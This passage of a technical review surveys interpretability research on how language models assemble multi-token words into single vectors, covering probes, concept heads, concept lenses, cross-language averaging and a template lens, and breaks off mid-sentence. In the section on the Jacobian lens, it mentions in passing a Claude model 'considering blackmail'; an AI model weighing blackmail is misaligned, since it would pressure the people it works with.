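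Researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each probe used the hidden state from one layer and position to identify either the token at that position, one of the three before it, or the next one. The researchers then tested the probes on multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles and on names in about 5,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly.

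At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and preceding tokens fell quickly over the early layers. The drop was weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, which is evidence against the idea that the probes were trained on too few names. Other tokens in the same texts showed no such drop.

Feucht and colleagues also used this drop to score token sequences and find the units that a model treats as words. A sequence's score rises if its own tokens become harder to read between layers 1 and 9, and falls if tokens outside it do. For LLaMA-2, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences from the Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names, but it found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, only 5% of the extracted sequences were words or names, while others were longer phrases such as "gold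 medalists". Erasure is therefore clear on average, but it is a poor test of whether a model has assembled a particular word.

### Decoding whole words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word that replaces those of its tokens. They first tested whether hidden states distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labelled each item as a word or nonword according to the four most similar hidden states in its training data.

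In LLaMA-2 7B, the classifier was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, it reached only 61%. If it had merely recognised tokens that often occur together, it should have done better there. Its errors included rejecting the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepting the nonword "nonwith".

This experiment shows that the model treats words differently from nonwords, but not that the hidden state identifies a specific word. To test whether it does, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then searched the input table for the vector closest to the hidden state at the last piece. At layer 15 of LLaMA-2, this was the original word's vector in over 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one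 layer. When a typo caused the split, about 40% matched the correctly spelled word at the best layer. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed similar trends.

Words that are always split into several tokens have no vector in the input table to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a new prompt as if it were a token's input vector. They prompted the model to repeat the word and counted a success if it wrote out all the original tokens. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, LLaMA-2 repeated up to 64% of the words. It repeated 77.4% of them when a success at any layer counted.

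LLaMA-2 can often reproduce a word's tokens from the kind of hidden state in which linear probes fail to find them, which suggests that "erasure" is too strong a word. The information seems to survive in a form that the model needs further layers to turn back into tokens. The probes' failure is evidence against a stored list of tokens, or at least against one that a linear probe can read. Repetition alone would not rule out a list, because a list would also let the model write the word out.

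### From attention to a whole word

To study how the vector forms, Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text. They compared how strongly the second token attended to the first with how strongly single-token words attended to the token before them. In LLaMA-2, attention within the two-token words was stronger in layers 1 and 2 but weaker from layer 3 to layer 17. This suggests that the model combines a word's tokens early and then attends little to the earlier ones.

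Kamoda and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-2 without running the model. They used the weights of its first attention layer to calculate which earlier token each token would attend to most. For "tarian", one part of the layer scores "Liber" highest. For "Jackson", another part gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The terms that depend only on position give higher scores to nearby tokens, so the layer attends most to tokens that are both related and close.

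The feed-forward layers also contribute. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, and set them to zero. The share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs had little effect. Some of this fall results from the test's design, because they removed the outputs most similar to the word and then measured similarity to the word.

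Their second test avoids this problem. They split the country names in questions about capitals, and LLaMA-2 answered 88% of the questions correctly. Removing random feed-forward outputs reduced accuracy to 74%, and removing the outputs that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model therefore uses the assembled word to recall facts.

### The two-stage account

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the assembly of words from tokens to specific parts of LLaMA-2 7B. They took 8,933 English words that each have their own token and ran the model on each word both whole and split in two. They measured canonicity, the cosine between the two versions' hidden states at the last position, at layer 30 of 32. A high value means the model has assembled the pieces into nearly the same vector it computes for the whole word.

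Canonicity also correlates with the model's predictions. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, "ad" + "vanced" works almost as well as "advanced". But after "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet", even though this split divides the word into grammatically meaningful pieces.

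To separate the effects of a layer's two parts, Busigin and Pinter paired successful and failed splits that share a token. For example, "po" + "or" assembles well, but "err" + "or" assembles badly. Using activation patching, they copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the final hidden state moved toward "poor". They expressed this movement as a share of the gap between the two runs, where 100% would mean that the failed run ended up as close to "poor" as the successful one.

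Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. It also made the model predict the same next token as after "poor" in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%. The effect is much weaker between separate words. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same intervention closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

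The other pairs share their first token. For example, "fo" + "lder" works and "fo" + "od" does not. For these pairs, the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because it is nearly the same in both runs, while the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the first token to the last position, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the token already there.

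The attention signal comes mainly from three attention heads, units that each gather information separately. Their output is still only weakly aligned with the whole word's input vector. The cosine between the two averages 0.053, though this is larger than the 0.016 typical of random directions.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the second stage. Kaplan's group describes the feed-forward layers as a store from which the model retrieves the word. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the feed-forward output of layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They take the lack of a sudden jump as evidence against retrieval. But they scaled the output after the layer had computed it, and scaling a retrieved vector this way would also have a gradual effect. Varying the attention signal that enters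 the layer would be a better test.

The value at zero, 0.78, is above the 0.65 average of the worst fifth of splits, even though the layer's feed-forward output is missing. Other layers must therefore do much of the computation that combines tokens into words, and removing the feed-forward output of layer 0 did comparable damage.

### Longer words and other architectures

For words split into three to six tokens, Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differ only in the first token, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They copied the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. Two-token words reached 80% of the gap by layer 2, and six-token words reached it by layer 6. The third token added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

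The tokens in between relay information about the first token. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states at all the middle positions with those of the failed word, canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The middle tokens were the same in both words, so the drop must come from losing information about the first token that had reached those positions. Each position passes this information on within a window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer later than the window for the position before it.

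Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers the process takes seems to depend on how a model encodes position. For two-token words, models that encode the relative distance between tokens by rotating vectors needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J, which uses rotation, reached 80% of the gap at layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. The two models also differ in size, though, and Busigin and Pinter say their explanation for the pattern is untested.

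If early layers assemble the word, the hidden state there should already indicate whether the assembly worked. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 states of the most successful fifth of splits and subtracted the average for the least successful fifth, which gave a concept vector for successful assembly. On words left out of the averages, this vector had an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a random successful split scores higher than a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. A vector built from isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences.

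These figures make the task look somewhat easier than it is, because Busigin and Pinter discarded the middle 60% of splits. Even so, shuffling the labels reduced the score to about 0.5, so the direction contains information. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

The study's main limitation is that it tests only words that have their own token, because canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most names don't have their own token. Frames are meant to represent these words, but Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them. The study also tests only English words.

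### Newer models and other languages

Instruction-tuned models can still perform well when text is split into tokens in unfamiliar ways. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) report in *Broken Tokens?* that these models keep up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when the text is split at random, and up to 90.8% when every character is a separate token.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the cause. They gave three models questions split into characters and counted how many of the usual tokens appeared among the five closest matches to any hidden state. The table gives the ranges across four question-answering benchmarks at each model's best layer for recovery.

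| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Usual tokens recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56% to 71% |

Yang and colleagues then removed the direction of each usual token from the hidden states at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in early layers, but hardly changed when it began in late layers. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced recovery of the tokens. These interventions are good evidence that the models use the recovered tokens.

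Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so recovery does not explain the differences between models. Yang and colleagues find that recovery in early layers correlates with robustness within a model family, but that differences between families are hard to explain. The recovered units are also tokens from the existing vocabulary, so the experiment does not show that the models assemble words that have no token.

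Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, studied such words in fourteen languages and with newer models, mainly Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that models often assemble a word in steps. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could decode "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token in the fifth. They saw this pattern in languages from English to Gujarati.

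In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally assembled more units than smaller ones, though the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. These studies only covered models with up to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest current models assemble words.

### Reading a word and writing one

Word frames and fused vectors describe different stages of a model's processing. A frame lists the unembedding vectors that LLaMA-2 uses in turn to output the tokens of a word such as "northeastern". The fused vector forms once those tokens are in the text, whether a user or the model wrote them.

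When a model generates text, it alternates between assembling words and predicting the next token. After it writes "astern", the last token of "northeastern", that token becomes part of its input. The early layers then assemble the whole word at that position, and the later layers prepare the next token. This may be why Kaplan and colleagues could decode fewer words from the later layers.

There is less evidence on how models turn words back into tokens. Feucht and colleagues mention that Elhage's group also found neurons in late layers that seem to do this. Such a neuron might respond to "st" and promote "rag", the next part of "straggler". *RomanLens* (2025) reports that, in languages with non-Roman scripts, a romanized form of a word appears in the middle layers before the model switches to the native script. A model may therefore hold a word in a form other than its final tokens even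 while preparing its output.

Frames are a poor description of a word that the model has read, because they depend on how the tokenizer splits the word. The frame of "advanced" has one column if the word is a single token and two if it is "ad" + "vanced". If the three token vectors are close to perpendicular, the two frames have a correlation near zero, as the frames of unrelated words would. Yet the model makes almost the same predictions after either version of the word. When it assembles the tokens into a word, it removes much of the dependence on the split.

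The early hidden states at a word's separate tokens do not match the columns either. The tokens of "Layla" are "L", "ay" and "la", but their hidden states come to represent "L", "Lay" and "Layla".

Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same table of token vectors for reading and writing, so a word frame in Gemma 2 also lists the vectors that enter the first layer. But the early layers then combine those vectors. Kaplan and colleagues also enabled LLaMA-2 to read or write a multi-token word in one step by turning fused vectors into new vocabulary entries.

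For each layer, they used the existing vocabulary to fit two rotations, one that best maps hidden states to input vectors and another that best maps them to unembedding vectors. They computed both with Schönemann's solution, which Valois and colleagues also use for concept frames. Applying the rotations to a word's fused vector gives the word an entry in both the input and unembedding tables. They then trained the new entries briefly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

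For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues also built entries by averaging the vectors of a word's tokens. On English Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new single-token words 17.1% of the time with fused vectors and 7.1% with averages. On Arabic Wikipedia, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%. Accuracy over all Arabic tokens was 53.2% with fused vectors, almost the same as the original model's 53.5%, but only 21.1% with averages. A single vector can therefore be enough for a model to write a word, if the vocabulary has an entry for it.

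In the later study by Mehta and colleagues, fused vectors beat averages in most languages with non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several of them. Averages did best in languages with Latin scripts. One possible reason is that tokenizers cut some non-Latin scripts into tiny pieces, and averaging them probably captures little about the word. Odia, for instance, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. Fused vectors did badly in languages that the model does not officially support, presumably because the model assembles their words less well.

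### Words that never decode

The 22.6% of multi-token words that never decoded in LLaMA-2 limit the fused-vector picture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words are missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for the words it can assemble beyond those in its vocabulary. Their word classifier often rejected rare and complex words, which fits this explanation. The meaning of such a word might remain spread over several positions, or the model might have learned little about it.

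Some failures may occur because the test requires the exact spelling. A hidden state could represent an obscure chemical as a type of solvent without containing enough detail to reproduce its name. One could test for this by giving the model the hidden state and asking what kind of thing the word refers to. Llama 3 and Yi also decoded more words than LLaMA-2 did.

In another respect, the test is lenient, because the 77.4% success rate counts a word if any layer works. Someone who wants comparable vectors for many words would normally take them all from one layer, and the best single layer worked for only 64%. The rate for dictionary words is probably lower still, because Kaplan and colleagues took their words from ordinary Wikipedia text, with 100 tokens of context before each, while WordNet contains many words and phrases that a model has rarely seen.

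Frames do not have this gap, because any word that a tokenizer can split has a list of token vectors. But the list exists even if the model has not learned the word, as with a nonword such as "nonwith". A fused vector that decodes correctly is at least evidence that the model recognises the word. For words that don't decode, a concept vector built from their last hidden states may average words that the model has not fully assembled.

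## Concept vectors from whole-word hidden states

Once a model has assembled a word, the hidden state at its last token is a single vector, however many tokens the word has. In LLaMA-2, "northeastern" and "king" then have vectors with the same number of dimensions, so researchers can subtract them, average them or train probes on them without padding or matching tokens by position. But a hidden state carries a lot of information besides meaning, such as the word's spelling and the model's guess about the next token, and researchers need to filter this out to get a concept vector.

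### Two routes for copying a word

One filter comes from research on how models copy text. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat a sequence it has already seen. For example, if a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", then when "w" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes the model more likely to predict "ax" next. Copying one token at a time cannot explain translation, because a French word and its English counterpart may have different numbers of tokens and no token in common.

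Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy words by two parallel routes. Token induction heads copy the literal tokens, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of the whole word.

To find the concept heads, they wrote prompts that contain random tokens and a name, then a line break, then the same random tokens and only the first token of the name. With "waxwing" as the name, the prompt would end in "w". They also made a corrupted version with different random tokens before the line break, which left the model nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it into the corrupted run. They measured whether this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, since a head that promotes a token two steps ahead may be carrying the whole word. A head that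 copies only the next token would promote "w" instead. For token heads, they replaced the names with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

They scored every head this way in LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 1,024 names. The best concept heads and the best token heads were mostly different. Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in LLaMA-2 raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points on average. In every model, the largest two-step effect was at least three times smaller with random tokens than with names, which suggests that concept heads don't just copy several tokens at once regardless of meaning.

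The token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When LLaMA-2 is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". In LLaMA-2, a head's concept score correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the last token of a name, as would be expected if detokenization stores the word's meaning at its last token.

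### Disabling the heads

Disabling many heads together gives better evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a partial second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or exact copies. One version used random tokens instead of words. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average output over 1,024 unrelated documents, and ran 1,024 prompts per task.

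In LLaMA-2, disabling the concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. With the token heads disabled, the model could still translate but could no longer copy random tokens. It could copy ordinary English words with either set of heads disabled, presumably because both sets can do this.

With 32 token heads disabled, LLaMA-2 paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and reordered several phrases. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other models got the same code wrong, so paraphrasing did not always preserve the meaning.

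The separation is cleaner in some models than in others. In OLMo 2, disabling concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, disabling token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models. In LLaMA-2, disabling concept heads hurt translation less for single-token French words than for multi-token ones. When a word is a single token, copying the token may be enough to pass on its meaning.

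The concept heads' output also seems largely independent of language. The researchers ran LLaMA-2 on a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted the outputs of its top concept heads into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. The test covers whole words because the model generated ten tokens, with the intervention applied at each step. However, the scoring is lenient, since an answer counts as correct if it contains the right word or is part of it.

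Other heads, called function vector heads, carry the output language. Todd and colleagues had earlier described these heads, which transmit the task a prompt sets. Inserting their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made LLaMA-2 answer in English without changing the meaning. The same swap failed between Spanish-to-Italian and Japanese-to-Chinese prompts, so language and meaning cannot always be separated this way.

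### From heads to a lens

If concept heads copy meaning and little else, their weights can filter hidden states. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built such a filter for LLaMA-2 7B and tested it on word analogies.

An attention head processes each hidden state with two matrices. The value matrix V compresses the state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and the output matrix O expands the result back to 4,096. Attention decides how much each position contributes, but the product OV determines what the head copies from a position. Adding these products for the 80 best concept heads gives what the researchers call the concept lens:

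L = Σ OV, summed over the chosen heads.

Feucht and colleagues built a token lens from the 80 best token heads in the same way. Both sums combine heads from different layers, although each head was trained on the states of its own layer. They justify this mainly by its success in earlier work.

To test whether Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "She travelled to Athens" and take the hidden state at the last token of "Athens" in a chosen layer. Do the same for every other word in the task, with the same opening phrase.
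2. Multiply each hidden state by L.
3. Subtract the vector for "Greece" from the vector for "Athens" and add the vector for "China".
4. Find the word whose transformed vector is nearest to the result, and count a success only if it is "Beijing".

They repeat this for every combination of two pairs in the task. According to the paper's abstract, the nearest word is the right one 80% of the time with the lens and 47% with raw hidden states. The abstract gives these figures just after the Athens example without specifying the task or layer, so we can't assume they are averages over all tasks.

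The lens does not change the arithmetic itself. Because L is a matrix, transforming three vectors and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first:

L h(Athens) − L h(Greece) + L h(China) = L [h(Athens) − h(Greece) + h(China)].

What it changes is which words count as near. The squared distance between two hidden states x and y becomes

(x − y)ᵀ LᵀL (x − y),

so LᵀL has the same role here as the matrix M in the causal inner product. Park and colleagues derived their matrix from the spread of the token vectors, whereas this one comes from what a set of heads copies.

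A two-dimensional example shows how this can help. The first number in each vector stands for meaning and the second for spelling. If the arithmetic gives (1, 3), "Beijing" is at (1, 0) and "China" is at (0, 3), then "China" is nearer to the result, at a distance of 1, while "Beijing" is at a distance of 3. If a lens shrinks the second number to a tenth, the result becomes (1, 0.3) and "China" moves to (0, 0.3). "Beijing" is now nearer, at a distance of 0.3, while "China" is still at a distance of 1.

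### Baselines and failures

Feucht and colleagues compared the concept lens with raw hidden states, the token lens and a sum of the OV products of all the model's heads. They included the sum to check whether any mixture of head weights would work. They also plotted the accuracy of random guessing and the model's own accuracy when it answered directly after five worked examples.

On capital cities and gendered family words such as uncle and aunt, the concept lens beat all three alternatives. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as asking the model directly. The token lens did better when the answer depended on spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, since a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling. Plural verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because the ending marks agreement and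 adds little meaning.

The test is stricter than many older analogy tests, which excluded the three input words from the possible answers. That exclusion can make a method look better than it is. If the difference between "Athens" and "Greece" were close to zero, the result would be near "China", and with "China" excluded, "Beijing" might be chosen simply because it is close to "China". Here "China" remains a possible answer, so the difference has to move the result closer to "Beijing" than to "China".

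Several tasks still failed or gave modest results. Present participles, the group that includes "dancing", did worse than capitals even though adding "ing" looks simpler. The wrong answer was often one of the input words. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the targeted lenses, which use only particular heads, did no better than the sum of all heads.

Some failures follow from the geometry. One set of pairs matches letters with words that start with them, such as R and "remember". If both "remember" and "ring" had the same difference from R, then

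remember − R = ring − R,

and the two words would need the same vector. Parallel differences therefore cannot represent a relation that links many words to one letter and still tell those words apart.

Feucht and colleagues give a similar reason for the poor results on opposites. "Possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, so a single difference vector that worked in both directions would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. This explanation applies if a task includes pairs in both directions. If every pair runs from the plain word to the prefixed one, as in "likely" to "unlikely", the differences could still be parallel, and the failure needs another explanation.

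Both lenses have full rank, so neither strictly projects hidden states into a smaller space, although the title's word "subspaces" might suggest otherwise. Each head's OV product has a rank of at most 128, but 80 of them together can cover all 4,096 dimensions. Still, the researchers could keep only the 256 strongest directions of each lens without losing accuracy, so most of the dimensions make no difference to these tasks.

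The study covers only one model, LLaMA-2. Its word lists range from common words to names such as "Valletta", but it uses the same method for all of them and does not break down the results by token count. We can't tell whether the arithmetic works as well for words split into several tokens as for single-token words.

### The mean of a concept across languages

The analogy test takes its direction from one pair of words at a time. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024; published at ACL 2025) instead averaged whole-word hidden states and tested the average by putting it back into the model. Their results are the best evidence that this kind of averaging can produce a usable concept.

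The researchers first tested at which layers LLaMA-2 7B determines the output language and the meaning of a translation. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a word to translate. The first prompt in a pair might have "book" to translate from German to Italian, and the second "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. When they copied from layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layers 12 to 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon", and from later layers the Italian word for "book". So the state at the end of the prompt acquires the output language before the meaning. The experiment used 200 pairs of prompts, but these contained only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts.

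This order fits two explanations. The model may represent the meaning separately from the language, or it may store a German "book" that it converts into an Italian "book" by a rule specific to that pair of languages. Averaging should distinguish them. Suppose the hidden state for a word in language i is a shared meaning c plus a language part lᵢ. The average over k languages is

c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ,

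which leaves the meaning at full strength. If meaning and language do not separate like this, the average is a mixture that matches no language, and translation should suffer.

Dumas and colleagues used prompts that translate the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated. They then inserted these averages at the last token of a different word in a French-to-Chinese prompt. The words can be averaged even if their token counts differ between languages, because each word contributes one vector per layer.

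The model gave the averaged concept in Chinese with high probability when the insertion started at any layer from 0 to 15, and with higher probability than when the hidden states came from a single German-to-Italian prompt. The paper plots this gain across 200 examples but does not state its size in the text. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B also translated better with the averaged hidden states.

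As a control, the researchers averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words, and the probability did not rise. The gain must therefore have come from adding other languages, not from averaging away the details of the prompt. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which words that the model represents well compensate for one that it represents poorly.

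The gain is harder to interpret because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included the hidden state for the word the model had to produce. Part of the improvement could come from copying that word rather than from meaning shared across languages. The published comparison is also with only one language pair, so the average may beat German without beating the best single language. Leaving out the answer's language and testing each remaining language separately could settle both points. An appendix reports the same experiment with other languages.

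The researchers judged translation accuracy only by the next token, so a multi-token answer counted as correct if its first token was likely. To test longer output, they had the model write definitions. The prompt listed words with their definitions and ended with a new word, whose hidden states they replaced at every layer with the averaged hidden states for another concept. The model then wrote a definition of the inserted concept. They drew the concepts from a list of 200 words for things that can be pictured, and used a separate language model to score how similar each definition was to reference definitions from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet.

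Definitions the model wrote from averaged hidden states scored as well as or better than those it wrote when it saw the word itself. Averages across languages did slightly better than hidden states from one language. None of the averaged prompts contained English words, so the English version of this test avoids the problem with Chinese. It is therefore better evidence for a shared meaning than the translation result, though similarity scores are only a rough measure of whether a definition is right.

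Both experiments used simple, concrete nouns that exist in many languages. The researchers did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no direct equivalent in other languages. Averaging across languages may work much better for "book" than for concepts that languages divide up differently.

### Words a model is about to say

All these methods use the state at a word the model has already processed. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described vectors for words a model has not yet produced and may never produce. The paper studies Anthropic's Claude models, mainly with the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, this lens finds the direction in a given layer that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Like Park and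 colleagues' theory, it works only for single tokens. When a model is considering blackmail, the lens shows "black" and "ext", and the reader has to guess the word.

An appendix extends the method to about 12,700 words, including multi-token ones, with what the researchers call a template lens. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get μ(w). With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, the vector for the word is

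t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ),

where λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable.

This is again an average multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, but here the covariance comes from the hidden states that the vector will be used to read. If λ is negligible, the dot product of t(w) with a centred hidden state does not depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike Valois and colleagues' reading of hidden states. The researchers also steer with the same vectors. This is less justified because reading and steering can need different directions.

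They tested the template lens on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For instance, a model has to identify Tchaikovsky before it can give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven vector changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The Jacobian lens could not produce this change using the first tokens of the two names. Over 126 questions, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate word much less often as the word's length rose from one token to four, and averaging the scores over the word's tokens did not help. The template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern in 112 pairs, 59 of which involved multi-token words.

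These results do not depend on the model writing the word, so they are good evidence that a single vector can represent a multi-token word inside a model's reasoning. The method is less reliable in the last layer, where the word the model was about to write appeared among the top ten only 67% of the time and a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top. It is also less reliable in early layers, where the lens sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate step. Outside the Claude models, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a version for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, with entries such as "ice cream".

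Someone still has to choose the words in advance. The researchers' alternative, the oracle lens, generates phrases freely, but it requires training two more models. In Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in whitened hidden states.

### Context, layer and position

Unlike a word frame, each of the hidden-state methods requires a choice of text, layer and position.

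| Method | Text to run | Layer | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frame | None | None (output table) | Every token, in order |
| Concept lens | One short phrase per word | One chosen layer | Last token of the word |
| Mean across languages | One translation prompt per language | A starting layer and all later ones | Last token of the word |
| Template lens | A few hundred passages per word | A separate vector for each layer | Just before the word |

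An opening phrase can settle which meaning of a word is intended. Analogies between countries and currencies were much less accurate without one, possibly because a word like "real" looks like a currency after "You will have to pay in" but not on its own. A frame for "real" is the same in both cases. But the opening phrase also adds its own component to every hidden state. Subtracting one word's hidden state from another's largely cancels this component, but it remains in a plain average unless researchers subtract a general mean.

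Choosing a layer can also introduce error. Accuracy varies by layer, so a researcher who picks the best layer after seeing the results will overstate how well the method works. Results from different experiments also don't directly show which layer to use. Dumas and colleagues found that inserting a mean still worked when they started at layer 15, but they replaced the states in all later layers too. Their result shows that the model had not finished processing the word by layer 15, but not that layer 15 alone contains the best vector for it.

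The position of the hidden state determines whether the vector represents a word already in the text or one the model may generate. A template vector for "northeastern" comes from the state before the word's first token. Averaging across both kinds of position would combine vectors with different functions.

The hidden-state methods also take more computation. The template lens needs millions of runs of the model for its 12,700 words, while concept frames need none. None of these studies compares hidden-state vectors with concept frames on the same words, so the gain in accuracy from the extra computation is unknown.

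## What an average over words keeps and loses

Concept frames, concept vectors from word pairs and averaged hidden states all rely on averaging the vectors of many words to isolate a shared concept and cancel everything else. But the average keeps everything the words have in common, which is often more than the concept.

### The premise

The case for averaging rests on the postulate by Valois and colleagues that a token's centred vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors:

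u(y) − u₀ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the vectors of all the concepts a model knows, the weights a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the token, and u₀ is the vocabulary's mean vector. "Queen" would have large weights on "female" and "royal" and a weight near zero on "vegetable".

On its own, the postulate rules out very little. If a model has more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, as superposition implies, weighted sums of the concept vectors can usually produce any vector in many ways. Suppose the vector for the concept "woman" equals "female" plus "adult human". Then u(woman) could be written as "woman" alone, with a weight of 0 on "female", or as "female" plus "adult human", with a weight of 1 on each. The weight on "female" has no definite value without a rule for choosing among these sums, such as using as few concepts as possible. Valois and colleagues acknowledge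 that concepts are interdependent, but they give no such rule.

### The 1/√n lemma

From the postulate, Valois and colleagues derive a lemma. If n tokens share a concept s, they claim, then the sum of the tokens' centred vectors is proportional to s, with an error of order 1/√n. Their proof splits the sum into two parts:

Σ (u(yⱼ) − u₀) = (the total weight on s) · s + (everything else).

They treat "everything else" as a sampling error that tends to zero as n grows.

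The leftover parts of the token vectors tend to zero in an average, but not in a sum. Suppose each token vector consists of a concept vector s of length 1 plus a leftover part of length 1, and the leftover parts are independent with a mean of zero. For 100 tokens, the leftover parts add up to a vector with a length of about √100 = 10. Dividing by 100 to get the average reduces that length to about 0.1. Confusing the sum with the average is harmless here, because the concept part has a length of 100 in the sum and 1 in the average, so the ratio of error to concept is about 0.1 either way. Rescaling the sum and the average to length one gives the same vector.

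The assumption of a zero mean matters much more. Subtracting u₀ makes the vectors average to zero over the whole vocabulary, but the words in a synset aren't a random sample of the vocabulary. Lexicographers grouped them by meaning, and any attribute that tends to accompany that meaning will have a nonzero average weight within the group. As n grows, the average approaches

a·s + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …,

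where a is the average weight on s among words with the concept, and each b is the average weight on another concept among the same words. Adding more words of the same kind estimates the b's more precisely without making them smaller.

Words can also fail to be independent. If the leftover parts of different words have an average cosine of ρ, then n words reduce the error only as much as

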